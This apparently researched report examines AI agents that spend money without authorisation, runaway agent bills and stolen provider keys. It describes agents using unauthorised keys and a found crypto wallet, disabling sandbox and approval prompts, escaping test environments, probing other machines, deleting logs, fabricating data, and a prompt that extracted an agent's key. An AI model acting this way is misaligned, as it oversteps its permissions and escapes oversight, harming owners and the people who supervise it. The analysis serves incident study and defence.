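Copying weights is the hardest route for an agent that runs on a closed model. A provider key doesn't give access to the weights, so the agent would need to get into the provider's internal systems. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so an agent that runs on one only needs to rent hardware to copy itself.

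Copied weights are also the hardest to deal with afterwards. Reid and colleagues treat rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, as a much larger version of the orphaned subagent problem. They argue that in an open environment, no one has the authority or the reach to shut down every copy. An agent that only holds a provider key is far from that situation, because all its instances still depend on one company.

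### Is the risk merely financial?

A reasonable objection is that an agent with a provider key puts little more than its owner's money at risk. The sandbox still protects local files, and the provider can stop further calls by cancelling the key. A company takes a similar risk when it gives an employee a payment card.

This is mostly right for instances without tools. They can produce text and run up a bill, and if the account has a hard cap, the owner knows roughly how big the bill can get. Treating every unexpected model call as an escape attempt would be an overreaction.

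Someone has to notice the agent's extra calls before anyone revokes the key. OpenAI advises customers to revoke credentials immediately if they suspect exposure, but these calls may not give them any reason for suspicion. The calls carry a valid key and go from the usual machine to an address the owner has allowed. A network tool such as the one in *Detecting Shadow AI* can identify a connection to a model provider, but a company that has approved the agent would expect to see that connection.

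Anyone who checks the usage records would see the increase. Its source is harder to identify when programs share a key, since any of them might have caused the jump in spending. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents not share credentials with each other or borrow those of the people they work for, so that an organisation can trace each action to someone responsible. Revoking a shared key is also more disruptive. If the key also runs a shop's customer-service chatbot, cancelling it takes the chatbot offline, so an owner who isn't sure that something is wrong may decide to wait.

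Revoking the key also doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A subagent with access to email could send a customer's records to the wrong person for a few cents' worth of tokens, and the bill would look normal. The objection is strong for an instance with a capped account and no tools. It is much weaker when the account is uncapped and nobody is checking it, and it fails when the instances can act outside the sandbox, because the harm they do then depends very little on how much they spend.

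## Have agents bought model calls that nobody authorised?

At least one agent has. In July 2026, a Codex session wrote scripts that spent about $453 in a day through a key its owner hadn't meant it to use. The owner, a developer posting on OpenAI's community forum as dev112, documented the case in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026). A second report, with much weaker evidence, describes a Codex agent that used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI and outside researchers have also described agents using keys, machines and money without permission for purposes other than buying model calls.

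### The Codex session that spent $453

The owner divided the analysis of a large collection of images and videos among ten Codex sessions. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription and used GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Each session's written brief told it to keep working until its batch was complete. The brief listed prohibitions, including "do not use the ChatGPT web UI", but didn't mention the metered API, because the owner had no plan to use it and never thought to forbid it.

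The sessions worked in subfolders of a project that also contained a live application. The `.env` file at the top of the project held an OpenAI key and a key to Google's Gemini models. The owner first said this file was in the session's working folder, but later clarified that the session was a few levels further down and had to go up the folder tree to reach it. That makes the session look more resourceful than an agent that finds a key by chance. But it also saved its scripts near the top of the project, so it seems to have treated the whole project as its working area.

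One session, which the owner calls s07, wrote four Python scripts that sent material to a model through the metered API, and a fifth that audited the results. The scripts could use either OpenAI or Gemini, with OpenAI as the default. Codex normally blocks network access, so the owner had presumably turned it on. The session checked that it could find OpenAI's API on the network. It wrote the 612-line script for the videos while six trial requests were still waiting for replies. It set that script not to run until all 1,367 results from another stage existed, and not to change existing shared files. The work was careful, but the excerpts that the owner published contain no reasoning about what it would cost.

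The owner says the session hit its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts, but the transcript doesn't clearly support that order. The line numbers the owner cites put the script code at the very beginning of a transcript of about 4,400 lines, and the limit notice at the very end. Codex also has to call its model to decide on each step, so a session with no quota left can't write anything. The session may have hit a limit more than once, or the transcript may be out of order, but the simplest reading is that it wrote the scripts while it still had quota.

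The order affects what the session did wrong. If the limit came first, the session got around a refusal. If the scripts came first, it may just have chosen the metered API as a convenient way to process over a thousand files. The owner hadn't approved the spending in either case.

In a later reply, the owner added that the main session did stop when it reached the limit. Codex then offered a choice between waiting for the quota to reset on 25 July and continuing through the API, and nobody chose the API. The scripts never reached that choice because they ran as separate programs with their own access to the keys and didn't need the subscription or the session that wrote them.

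OpenAI's usage export shows 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens (about 56.3 million input and 5.9 million output) on 19 July, all through one key. The average request used about 29,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, and cost about 24 cents. No single request would have looked alarming. Three automatic top-ups charged the owner's card a total of $329.25 during the incident, and the month's bill came to $812.47 despite a $600 limit on the account.

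The charges were for GPT-5.5, an older model than the one running the session. The scripts may have taken the model name from the `.env` file, which also named a model for the application to use. An agent that buys inference can choose a model other than its own, and may have good reason to do so for bulk work.

The scripts used the Gemini key as well. Google's daily spending chart rises sharply over the same period, but the owner can't tell how much of that came from the scripts because the application used the same key. Neither company could have stopped the work by cancelling its own key, because the scripts could have continued with the other company's models.

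Codex's request log contained the session's subscription traffic but none of the metered calls, because the Python programs made those calls themselves and Codex only ran the command that started the script. The owner found the charges on OpenAI's billing dashboard. OpenAI could have recorded the requests, but the owner hadn't switched on request logging for that project, and switching it on later doesn't recover earlier requests. OpenAI's support staff asked for example request IDs, but the owner had none.

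The owner accepts some responsibility. They had used Claude Code as their main agent for years, and in their experience it always asked before spending money or found a free alternative. They came to expect this of agents in general and didn't check whether it was true of Codex. They also ran autonomous agents in a project that contained live keys. After the incident, they disabled the keys in the file, looked for other copies, stopped the Codex processes and replaced the keys.

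All this comes from one user, but it is a good account of its kind because the user kept the usage export, invoices, screenshots and transcript, and published corrections that complicated their original story. OpenAI's first support reply confirmed that the company bills calls from such scripts as API usage, but didn't confirm what this session did. A support specialist then closed the case without compensation. OpenAI staff later replied on the forum that they were reviewing the issue, and closed the thread. The charges and the scripts seem well supported, but the claim that the session was responding to its subscription limit is less certain.

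### A report of 826 child tasks

The larger case comes from a secondary source. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 10 July a user with no spending cap asked an early test version of Codex to check the interface of one product module. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol without asking. It then worked on server infrastructure, login systems, audits and release preparations.

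If the child tasks were ordinary subagents, the agent could start them without a stray key, using access its owner had already given it, but at a scale nobody had approved. Codex's usual limit of six open threads wouldn't prevent that, because it doesn't cap the total number of threads opened over time.

The $78,000 is an estimate, and it isn't clear how much of it the user had to pay. It averages about $94 per task. Cross also reports that local counters recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for a group of 104 tasks. Even if the whole $78,000 had gone on that group, the average price would be only 53 cents per million tokens. That price is possible if nearly all of the tokens were cached input, but the counters may have counted the same text more than once.

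The most serious claim is that the agent deleted most of its own logs, because an agent that hides its spending is much harder to supervise than one that only spends too much. But a test version of a program can also lose logs through an ordinary fault, and the missing logs are what someone would need to tell which happened. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads, which contained only basic details and no record of what the agent had done. The case is worth knowing about, but it is weak evidence.

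### Nested sessions and borrowed keys

OpenAI has seen one of its models start a second copy of Codex. The incident appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which covers an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI paused staff access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions. It then added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity.

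The nested Codex session was one of the incidents the monitor missed. The model needed a command-line tool for Linear, a project-tracking service, and started another Codex session to reach it. It ran that session with an option that turns off Codex's approval prompts and sandbox, although the job didn't require this. OpenAI objects to the permissions and doesn't mention the cost, which was probably small and far less than the damage the new session could have done.

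In another incident that the monitor missed, the model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It began exploring the same employee's other running machines, then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. The model might have been looking for the missing resource or a replacement, but the published description is too short to tell.

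Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found other agents, which seemed to be OpenAI's, searching the web for exposed API keys and using them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. One of the keys was on an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub. The data was public and almost anyone could apply for a key, so the agents were getting around a restriction on automated access rather than stealing secrets.

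None of the keys that Nolan describes belonged to a model provider. They gave the agents crime figures and couldn't be used to buy inference. But the finding shows that agents will look for a key well beyond the project they are working on. Someone who accidentally publishes a provider key may have to worry about agents as well as human thieves.

OpenAI has since begun disclosing some of its agents' misbehaviour. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that used exposed credentials without authorisation while answering a question about earnings in a California county. It failed to find the figures and then made some up. Again, the agent used credentials to seek information, and there is no sign that it bought model calls.

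The worst incident involved unauthorised use of computing power. In July, models in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took control of part of a customer's application on another cloud platform. They also found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. Some of these might have worked as provider keys, because Hugging Face sells access to models as well as hosting them. But OpenAI describes the agents using the credentials to break into servers, mainly to look for answers to their tests, and doesn't describe them paying for inference.

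### Access and authority to spend

After reading about the $453 session, another forum user concluded that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost". dev112 thought this was a better summary than anything in the original post. A provider can check what a key is able to do, but not what its owner has agreed to, so OpenAI charged the account whose key the requests carried, which was the application's.

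The session had authority to do nearly everything it did. The owner had asked it to analyse those files and to keep going until it finished, and had agreed to use OpenAI's models for the work. But it did not have permission to charge a different account. dev112 wrote that they didn't mind an agent spending money, but did mind it making the decision to spend.

A sentence in the brief forbidding metered APIs might well have prevented the charges. The owner's new briefs include one, along with an instruction to save progress and stop at any usage limit. Both are easy to add, and other owners should probably copy them. But nobody can list every resource an agent might find, and a list of prohibitions may even suggest that everything else is allowed. The original brief ruled out the ChatGPT website, which may have made the API look like the proper option.

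Agents also break rules that their owners do write down. In one of OpenAI's July examples, the internal model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark it was working on asked people to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember helped. A spending rule at the top of a brief could therefore have less effect after the agent has worked for two days.

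By the usual standard, the model is at least partly at fault. A competent contractor who found the client's credit card in a drawer would ask before using it, however urgent the job. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that misalignment includes actions that a developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. The model's actions in the Codex session fit that description, even though they broke no written rule.

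The argument against blaming the model is that people usually want a coding agent to try another route when one fails. A forum user gave the example of Codex switching between ways of connecting to GitHub. dev112 agreed that this is useful and suspected that the same habit had led to the charges. The GitHub routes are all free, but an agent has to recognise for itself when a route costs money, unless its training or harness makes that clear.

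Developers can probably teach agents to recognise it. The owner's experience with Claude Code suggests that an agent can be useful for years and still ask before it spends money, although this is one person's impression and the two products have different harnesses as well as different models. Persistence seems to make agents less likely to ask. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept looking for a way past it.

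Another forum user blamed the owner for leaving an unprotected key within an autonomous agent's reach, and argued that people should run agents in environments where the agents don't have to be trusted. This is sound practical advice, but blaming the owner is less convincing as a full explanation, because a developer may have a good reason to leave a key within reach. For example, an agent testing a chatbot needs the chatbot's key, but permission to run ten tests doesn't authorise it to process an entire video library.

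OpenAI disclosed that, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money to complete a task. Forlini reports that the model considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission. It wrongly concluded that it could use the wallet because the details were public and the "funds could be stolen anytime". Later it reconsidered whether the payment was ethical and concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

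The model considered, unprompted, whether it had the authority to pay, but answered with facts about what it could access, so a missing instruction doesn't explain that payment. It could have asked the testers, or reported that it couldn't finish the task without money. The wallet case is the closest published parallel to the Codex charges. It makes it more plausible that the model was at fault there too, although the Codex owner had no comparable record of the model's reasoning to examine.

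On this evidence, the model's failure to ask permission explains the $453 better than the reachable key does. Moving the key is still the better fix, because the owner can do it in a few minutes but can't do the new round of training needed to change how a model weighs persistence against permission.

### Motive, and the cases nobody found

The Codex session appears to have been trying to finish its job. It organised its scripts around the stages of the assigned work, made one stage wait for another and wrote an audit to run at the end. All the charges on the OpenAI key fell on a single day. The owner doesn't report any calls unrelated to the images and videos, or any made after the batch was complete, which would have been more likely if the agent had wanted computing power for some purpose of its own.

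The owner couldn't read the 1,917 requests. The bill shows how large they were and which model handled them, and the transcript shows what the scripts were for. Requests of about 29,000 tokens are consistent with analysing images and video, but also with many other uses. Nobody has confirmed that the requests were made to complete the task, but that is by far the most likely explanation because it fits all the other evidence.

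OpenAI had much better evidence in its own cases, since it could read its models' reasoning. In the wallet case, the reasoning is about completing the task. When the internal model worked around a scanner that had blocked an access token, it told the user what it was doing, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden plan. The Hugging Face incident is less reassuring, because OpenAI found that agents had pooled the computing power of separate runs, and that some had stopped working on their own tasks and begun seeking access and credentials useful to the group.

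Written reasoning isn't a complete record of why a model acts, and someone has to read it. OpenAI didn't discover the wallet payment until September, more than two months after it happened. In October, the company added four incidents from June to its list, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. The list then had 19 entries. OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, as Forlini points out, so the company can leave incidents out.

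Outside the company, people found these cases through luck and curiosity. DeGraff and other independent researchers traced the agents that reused keys by searching the web for signs of them. The Codex owner found the extra $453 in charges on a billing page, but it might not have stood out on a busier account. Cross reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day in August.

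Collections of cases have the same weakness. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the catalogue, and METR can't rule out more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

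The catalogue can't provide a rate either. METR took 18 of the incidents from its own tests, choosing the ones it found most interesting, and another 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models. A company that publishes more will appear more often, even if its agents behave no worse. To estimate how often agents buy model calls without permission, someone would need to take a large sample of ordinary sessions, match every charge on every key the agents could reach to the program that caused it, and ask the owners which charges they had approved.

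## How large are the bills when an agent simply fails to stop?

An agent can also run up a large bill with a key it is allowed to use. The accidents people reported in 2026 cost from about $1,000 for a weekend of coding to about $50,000 for less than an hour of bookkeeping. The owners had given these agents access to the accounts that were billed, and the agents, or the software around them, didn't stop.

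### Retrying a tool that can't succeed

When a tool fails, the model can end its loop with a message reporting that it couldn't do the job, or it can try again. If the tool never works and the model keeps retrying, the loop continues until it hits a limit or a person stops it.

An agent that failed to stop seems to have run up a $50,000 bill at a global financial-services company. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which covers what its investigators and testers have seen. Pogorelec (2026) brought it to wider attention in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) used that coverage to describe it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company was using the agent to sort out anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a null marks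 missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions, because the company had given it both read and write access to its billing databases.

These figures are hard to explain with one conversation, because they work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each. A request to Claude Fable 5.2 with 400,000 tokens of fresh input would cost about that much, but the model would need far longer than a quarter of a second to answer it. The agent was probably making many calls in parallel, or some of them went to other expensive services. Churchill describes them only as "high-cost API calls", so model use may account for only part of the bill.

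Ordinary software testing might well have caught the fault. A tester could put a corrupted record in a copy of the ledger, break the formatting tool and count the retries. Churchill argues that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it, since there was no adversary, and that is true of simulated attacks.

### How the cost grows with each step

Each retry in a conversation costs more than the last, because the harness re-sends the whole history, including failed attempts. As in the earlier formula, the re-sent text grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples this part of the bill.

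The table extends the earlier example of a Claude Fable 5.2 session that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step, half of them output. It assumes the model can accept a conversation as long as the last row requires.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 million | $58 | $4.60 |
| 200 | 23.9 million | $195 | $11 |
| 400 | 87.8 million | $710 | $30 |
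| 800 | 335.6 million | $2,701 | $91 |

Without caching, going from 400 steps to 800 multiplies the cost by 3.8. Caching cuts the price of the repeated text to a fortieth, but the harness still re-sends all of it, so the cost still eventually grows with the square of the number of steps. In this example, the new text and output cost 3 cents a step at any conversation length, while re-reading the history costs 1 cent for every 50,000 tokens. The bill grows almost in a straight line until the history reaches 150,000 tokens, about 130 steps in, when re-reading becomes the larger part of each step's cost. By the last row, doubling the steps triples the bill.

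An agent that checks a stuck job at long intervals may miss the cache and pay the full input price every time.

Codex and similar harnesses summarise long conversations, a process known as compaction, which lets a runaway agent continue past the point where the model's limit on text should otherwise stop it. If the harness compacts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, an average step costs about 5 cents. At one step every ten seconds, the agent spends $19 an hour, or about $1,200 between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

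That would be a nasty surprise for one person, but a single agent in a single conversation runs up charges fairly slowly. At these prices, a five-figure bill within a day requires many agents running at once or a tool that costs much more than tokens.

### A client that kept restarting

An agent can get stuck in a loop even when its model isn't unusually persistent. In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user describes about 25,660 calls between midday on 29 July 2026 and 4 a.m. the next day. The sessions were supposed to generate images, but they kept checking whether the images were ready without ever reaching the step that makes one, so the user received none.

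The user's logs are evidence of a fault in the Codex app. They record about 280 session launches over roughly 32 hours. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, or about once every 23 minutes (the user's figure of 5.5 minutes doesn't fit those numbers). There were 399 compactions on 29 July, and several sessions compacted 13 or 14 times within a minute. The user found no login, quota, rate-limit or image-generation errors.

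The user concludes that the app got stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting. This fits what they saw on screen, where the app slowed down, went blank and asked them to log in again before the old sessions resumed. The diagnosis is the user's, not OpenAI's, but they kept the original logs and offered to share extracts with OpenAI's engineers.

They also corrected a mistake in how they had described 9.31 billion tokens of traffic from a somewhat longer period. They had first called these billed tokens, but 97.9% were cached text that the sessions had sent repeatedly. At the November price of GPT-6.2 Sol, 9.31 billion tokens of fresh input would cost about $18,600. With 97.9% at the cached rate and the rest as fresh input, the total is about $1,300. Token counts in reports of runaway agents are therefore a poor guide to cost unless the report separates cached from fresh text.

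This user lost a plan's usage allowance. The quota stopped the loop after 25,000 useless calls. On a metered key with no limit, the sessions could have continued until someone closed them.

### A wallet that refilled itself

A prepaid balance can stop an agent in the same way, unless the owner has turned on automatic top-ups. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, had set his token wallet to refill by $1,000 each time it ran out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Jenkins checked a dashboard and found that his weekend's coding had cost $1,000. Many of his staff have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but he had exempted himself.

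The headline slightly overstates the agent's fault. Jenkins was directing the work from his phone, and he says that only some of the money was wasted, partly on the agent's own mistakes and partly because he kept approving ideas that took the work in directions he didn't want. This is the mildest of the accidents, since the owner was present and lost track of the total. He would have checked it sooner if his balance had run out, but automatic top-ups kept adding money, as they did in the $453 Codex case, where the owner was unaware of the charges.

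### Servers that piled up

The most expensive retries are those that leave something running. In May, an agent tried to join DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account from the network's side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. The agent, using the name JertLinc3522, wrote that its user had asked it to index the network and had given it a key, expiring the following week, to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

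The technical details come from *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). The agent rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory, for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. When its deployment ran into errors, it resubmitted the same template repeatedly, and each attempt created more servers and load balancers (which spread traffic between servers). Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross names Lan Tian as the operator, but Lan Tian's post contradicts this, so the article's other details may also be unreliable.

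An unwanted server keeps costing money until someone deletes it, whereas a failed model call costs money only once. Suppose an agent starts five servers, then another five every hour. After 24 hours the owner has paid for 1,500 server-hours, compared with 120 for the first five alone. The total grows with the square of the running time, much as the cost of a conversation grows with the square of its length, but there is no cache to reduce the bill.

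Some DN42 members tried to mislead the agent, exhaust its context or waste its Amazon traffic, which may have increased the bill, but Cross attributes most of the charges to the repeated deployments. Cross also interprets the agent's persistence as resistance to shutdown, which seems wrong. The people it ignored were strangers in a chat channel, and an owner wouldn't usually want strangers to be able to cancel an agent's work. The operator, who did have that authority, cancelled the work.

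### The accidents compared

| Case | Amount | Duration | Cause | How someone noticed | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Retries after a formatting tool failed | Unclear, though it disrupted live transactions | Security firm's report on an unnamed company, with details from later coverage |
| Codex image jobs | One plan's usage allowance | About 16 hours | Probably a fault that restarted sessions | The app slowed down and the allowance ran out | User's own analysis of their logs |
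| Maxio coding session | About $1,000 | A weekend | Drifting conversation and automatic top-ups | The owner checked a dashboard | Interview with the owner |
| Amazon servers | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | About 24 hours | Oversized servers and repeated deployments | The operator saw the charges about a day later | Witness's post, with details from a less reliable article |

The AWS activity log records a new server or model call within minutes, but the cost takes about a day to reach the billing data (InfoQ, 2026). An agent that spends $50,000 in an hour could therefore finish long before an owner who watches only the charges sees any of them. The owner of the Amazon servers could have spotted them within minutes, but only by checking the log.

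### Expensive work that somebody approved

The biggest bills are often intentional. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, ran about 100 Codex instances on the project at once. They used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's models in 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws, merged duplicate bug reports and wrote fixes. OpenAI covered the cost as research into how people might build software if they didn't have to limit their token use.

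The bill covers 7.6 million requests and 603 billion tokens, an average of 17 cents and about 79,000 tokens per request. None of those requests would look odd in a log. Steinberger had switched on Fast Mode, which runs the model at a higher price, and he says the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it. By his estimate, then, the setting added about a million dollars, many times the combined cost of all the accidents in the table.

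Heavy use is also becoming routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI coding budget within four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in a single month after giving staff uncapped access.

At this level of spending, an owner can easily miss an accident. The $453 that the Codex scripts spent in a day would be hard to overlook for a developer who normally spends $20 a day, because it is more than 20 times the usual amount. For the median OpenAI researcher, it is 19% of a day's use, which could be normal daily variation. On Steinberger's account, which averaged $43,500 a day, it is about 1%. The accounting agent's $50,000 would add only 21% to the daily bill of a hundred researchers who each used $2,400.

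A runaway agent is easier to spot by how fast it spends than by its total bill. Steinberger's hundred agents together averaged about $1,800 an hour, and the accounting agent spent at least 27 times that, so it would stand out on an hourly chart of nearly any account. The weekend loop, at $19 an hour, would go unnoticed in the ordinary spending of any large team.

The number of calls isn't a dependable warning either. Earlier in July, the Codex user had run bigger jobs that made more calls and finished normally, whereas the calls on 29 July produced nothing. Comparing calls with finished work would catch that sort of failure even on a busy account, but the owner needs a way to count finished work. That is easy with images and much harder with an open-ended research task, where an agent may make thousands of useful calls before it has anything to show.

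### Does anyone know how often it happens?

People mostly write about accidents that are large or funny. An agent that wastes $40 overnight is probably much more common than one that wastes $6,500, but its owner has little reason to tell anyone. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about large losses, and the financial company in Mandiant's report is anonymous. Many of the people who publicise these cases sell security products or advice. The known bills are therefore likely to be larger than the typical one, and surely far more cases have happened than have been reported.

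*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a larger collection from the data-security company Cyera, has the same problem. It covers 188 incidents in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The text lists 19 cases of financial harm and the chart shows 10, and the category includes trading agents that lost money as well as runaway bills. Cases of deleted data and code are several times as common, with 65 in the text and 69 in the chart. Agents may delete things more often than they overspend, but a missing database is also much easier to notice than a few hundred extra dollars on a bill.

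Surveys can at least produce percentages, because they ask a defined group of companies. Lichtenberg cites one by WitnessAI, in which 68% of US companies said that some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened "mostly or always". But a project can go over budget because staff like using it. Cross cites an April report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that most enterprises running agents had had at least one incident involving them in the previous year. Cross's summary could mean either that more than a third of the enterprises had direct financial losses as a result or that more than a third of the incidents caused such losses. Either way, the figure doesn't isolate runaway spending, since a company can also lose money when an agent deletes data or sends a payment to the wrong person.

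Model providers are in a much better position to work out a rate. They have records of the calls on every account, and for products such as Codex they could look for sessions that restart dozens of times or repeat the same failing request. They also handle complaints and refund requests. No provider seems to have published a rate. Providers may feel little urgency about metered accounts, where wasted calls also earn them money. They have more reason to measure the waste on flat-rate plans, because they bear part of its cost.

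## Can outsiders take the key or make the agent overspend?

Outsiders can do both. A thief who copies a provider key can usually use it from anywhere, and someone who never sees the key may still be able to trick an agent into wasting its owner's money. Theft is the bigger problem so far, with reported losses from about $6,000 to nearly $1 million. Most of the evidence that outsiders can trick agents into overspending comes from experiments.

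### The agent that gave away its key

METR (2026), which keeps the catalogue of agent incidents, reports that it lost a key in March. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher had put the agents online behind a Google login, but the AI-written app had a flaw that silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone who found the site could talk to the agents.

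METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents to reveal its provider key, and it did. They also added their own login so they could get back into the server. Over the next three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't lose that money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

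Training the agent to refuse such a request might not have been enough. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an OpenClaw agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. An agent that won't reveal its key might similarly share the settings file that contains it.

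The theft used about $28,600 of credits a day, roughly two-thirds of what Steinberger's hundred Codex agents spent. METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its staff often run tests that use huge numbers of tokens. They were used to seeing odd errors, including rate-limit errors, which a provider returns when an account sends too many requests.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users.
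- It wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and it had no way to set a limit on that kind of key.

Once METR realised that the extra use wasn't part of a test, it traced the calls to the researcher's server. It shut the server down, replaced the credentials on it, cut off the researcher's access and told the AI company. METR and an outside security firm found no sign that the attacker had got anything beyond the one key.

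METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and researchers now need a security review before they put an app online. It has also expanded its monitoring, reduced false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner and added spend alerts where it could. The new rules might have kept the key off the server. The monitoring and alerts would have helped only after the key was stolen, but they could have ended the theft well before three weeks had passed.

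In this case people did the spending, and the agent only gave them the key. But none of METR's three reasons for missing the spending depends on who did it. If an agent had made the calls, METR could have missed them for as long or perhaps longer, because they would have come from a server where agents were already working. The main reason not to generalise from this case is that METR had free credits. A customer who pays by card would normally get an invoice, or a call from the bank, within a month.

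### Thefts from smaller accounts

Theft is much more obvious on a quiet account. A three-developer software company in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, its account ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. That would have paid for 38 years of normal use. One of the developers wrote on Reddit that someone had apparently stolen the key and that the bill could bankrupt the company. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

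Two posts on Google's developer forum describe smaller losses. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the key belonged to a prototype that nobody had used for months. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, the user had created the key during a Google training session and says they never shared it.

| Account | Loss | Duration | Average per hour | Usual spending |
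|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in credits | 3 weeks | $1,200 | High and irregular |
| Company in Mexico | $82,314 | 48 hours | $1,700 | $180 a month |
| Unused prototype | About $6,000 | 40 minutes | $9,000 | Almost nothing |
| Key from a training session | $6,909 | About a month | $10 | Not stated |

The prototype had the fastest spending but one of the smallest losses, because Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly after the spike. Whoever had the key from the training session sent over a billion requests, but Google refused 99% of them for exceeding the rate limit. If the refused requests had gone through at the same average price, the bill would have been about $690,000. A flood of refused requests is also a good sign that something is wrong, but METR's dashboard wasn't showing them to everyone.

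Victims can't count on a refund. In the training-session case, Google's support staff said they generally treat even use the customer never intended as "valid usage" unless an error by Google caused it. They referred the case to a specialist team.

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, mentions two larger losses, a $25,000 bill for a software architect and one of nearly $1 million for an unnamed organisation.

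### The trade in stolen model access

Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after the large language models it gives access to. Thieves can use the stolen access themselves or sell it. *Signing in without actually signing in*, from the login-security company Okta, analyses a batch of stolen data that someone released for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 computers infected with infostealers, malware that collects passwords and other credentials.

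The batch contained 24 provider keys that still worked, for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, and 561 session tokens for Anthropic, 164 of which hadn't expired. A session token keeps someone logged in to a website, so a thief who copies it may not need a password. Okta also found over 9,000 unexpired tokens for Google, but these cover all of Google's services, so they aren't a good measure of stolen AI access.

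Twenty-four keys is about one for every 245 computers. The actual rate may be higher, because sellers release these batches to attract paying subscribers and may keep more valuable data for customers. Some newer infostealers also search specifically for the configuration files of AI tools, where OpenClaw and similar agents may keep their keys.

Keys that leak in public seem to be worth much less. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) searched files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking site, and found 647 keys to AI services, of which only three still worked. Many of the files were old, and Fishbein suspects that providers scan the site and cancel any keys they find. Such scans wouldn't catch a key that an infostealer took from someone's computer unless the stolen data became public.

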